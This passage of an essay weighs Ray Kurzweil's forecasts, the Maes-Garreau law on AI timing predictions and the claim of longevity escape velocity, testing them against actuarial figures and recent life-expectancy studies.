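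A small group of colleagues at one university is too small a sample to establish a law. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea using a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Where they could, they compared that date with how long the forecaster could expect to live. The dates fell well before and well after the forecasters' likely deaths, with no cluster at the end of life.

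This is strong evidence against the strict form of the law, in which people predict dates at the very end of their own lives. It does not rule out a milder bias toward dates within their lifetimes. The test also covered predictions of human-level AI, while Maes's colleagues were predicting something that would save them from death, which gives people a much stronger reason for wishful thinking.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' and like past predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* is less pessimistic, calling such forecasts "potentially fairly informative". But it finds a bias toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic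 predictions more likely to get published.

Kurzweil's two main dates don't fit the Maes-Garreau law well. He was born in February 1948 and published the 2029 forecast at 51, when an American man of that age could expect to live to about 78, or until 2026. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so by ordinary statistics he chose dates he would probably not live to see, though he expects to see them because of another forecast.

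### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes, so that on average they get no closer to death as they age. Kurzweil has given dates for it over a period of 25 years.

| When he gave the date | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* | Within ten years, so by 2011 | 10 |
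| 2016, cited by Luu | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024, the Guardian interview | Early 2030s | About 6 to 9 |
| 2026 | "Around 2032" | 6 |

Between 2001 and 2016, Kurzweil's predicted date for escape velocity moved 18 years later, so it was further away in 2016 than in 2001. Luu treats this as typical of Kurzweil. Since 2016, however, the date has slipped by only about three years over ten years, and the wait has become much shorter. If he had kept the goal as far ahead as it was in 2016, he would now be predicting 2039. If Kurzweil sticks to 2032, people will soon be able to judge the forecast.

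His related forecasts for life expectancy have already failed or soon will. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would be "over one hundred" in 2019 and 120 in 2029. American life expectancy in 2019 was 78.9.

Luu traces the mistake to the numbers Kurzweil started from. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now growing by almost half a year annually. One more doubling would bring the rate to a full year. But American life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years annually, and the worldwide figure of 0.3 owed a lot to poorer countries catching up. From 0.2, the rate would have to double more than twice to reach a full year.

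For his prediction to come true, medical progress would have to become about five times as fast. An adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age, so it rises by about 9 percent a year. To cancel that rise, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 percent each year. Halving all adult death rates would add about eight years to life expectancy, so a gain of 0.2 years annually corresponds to yearly cuts of less than 2 percent.

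Even then, people would still die. An American man of 84, the age Kurzweil will reach in 2032, has roughly a 9 percent chance of dying within a year. If medicine held that risk constant, he would have less than a one in three chance of living another 13 years, until 2045. For him to be likely to see the merger, doctors would have to reverse much of his aging as well as stop it.

Recent research on lifespan suggests the opposite. In October 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived people. Life expectancy had risen more slowly over that period than before. They concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100 unless scientists found a way to slow aging. The main reason is that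 saving a baby adds about 80 years of life, while curing an 85-year-old of one disease adds only a few, because another disease soon follows.

In 2025 José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas used data from 23 rich countries and six forecasting methods to estimate the average lifespan of people born in each year. For people born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, they expect a gain of only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, and they don't expect the average to reach 100 for any of these birth years.

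Five and a half months is almost the half year that Kurzweil cited in 2001. He expected that figure to double, but it has fallen by about half for people born later.

Kurzweil answers that AI-driven medicine will break the old trend. In his 2010 assessment he argued that medicine had progressed slowly because it relied on accidental discoveries, and that it had just become an information technology. He said scientists could now read genes, design treatments on computers and test them in simulations that improved every year. He has since added to this argument that AI can search through billions of possible drugs.

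The two studies can't refute this, because they project from past death rates, and a treatment that slowed aging would make those rates a poor guide. Olshansky and his colleagues explicitly make that exception. The slowdown in the cohort study also doesn't show that treatments for old age must fail, because more than half of it comes from smaller gains in survival before the age of five, when deaths had already become so rare that little improvement was possible.

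But Kurzweil first said that medicine had changed in this way more than sixteen years ago, and between 2010 and 2019 American life expectancy rose by about four months. AI is far more capable now, but a drug would probably have to be in human trials already to help most old people by 2032, and nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows aging in people.

If the forecast applies to whole populations, national statistics will show whether it came true, because death rates among the old would have to fall by about 8 percent a year. Kurzweil sometimes limits it to the people most diligent about their health. These people already live longer than average, so researchers would need to follow them for years to tell whether they had reached escape velocity or were only aging well.
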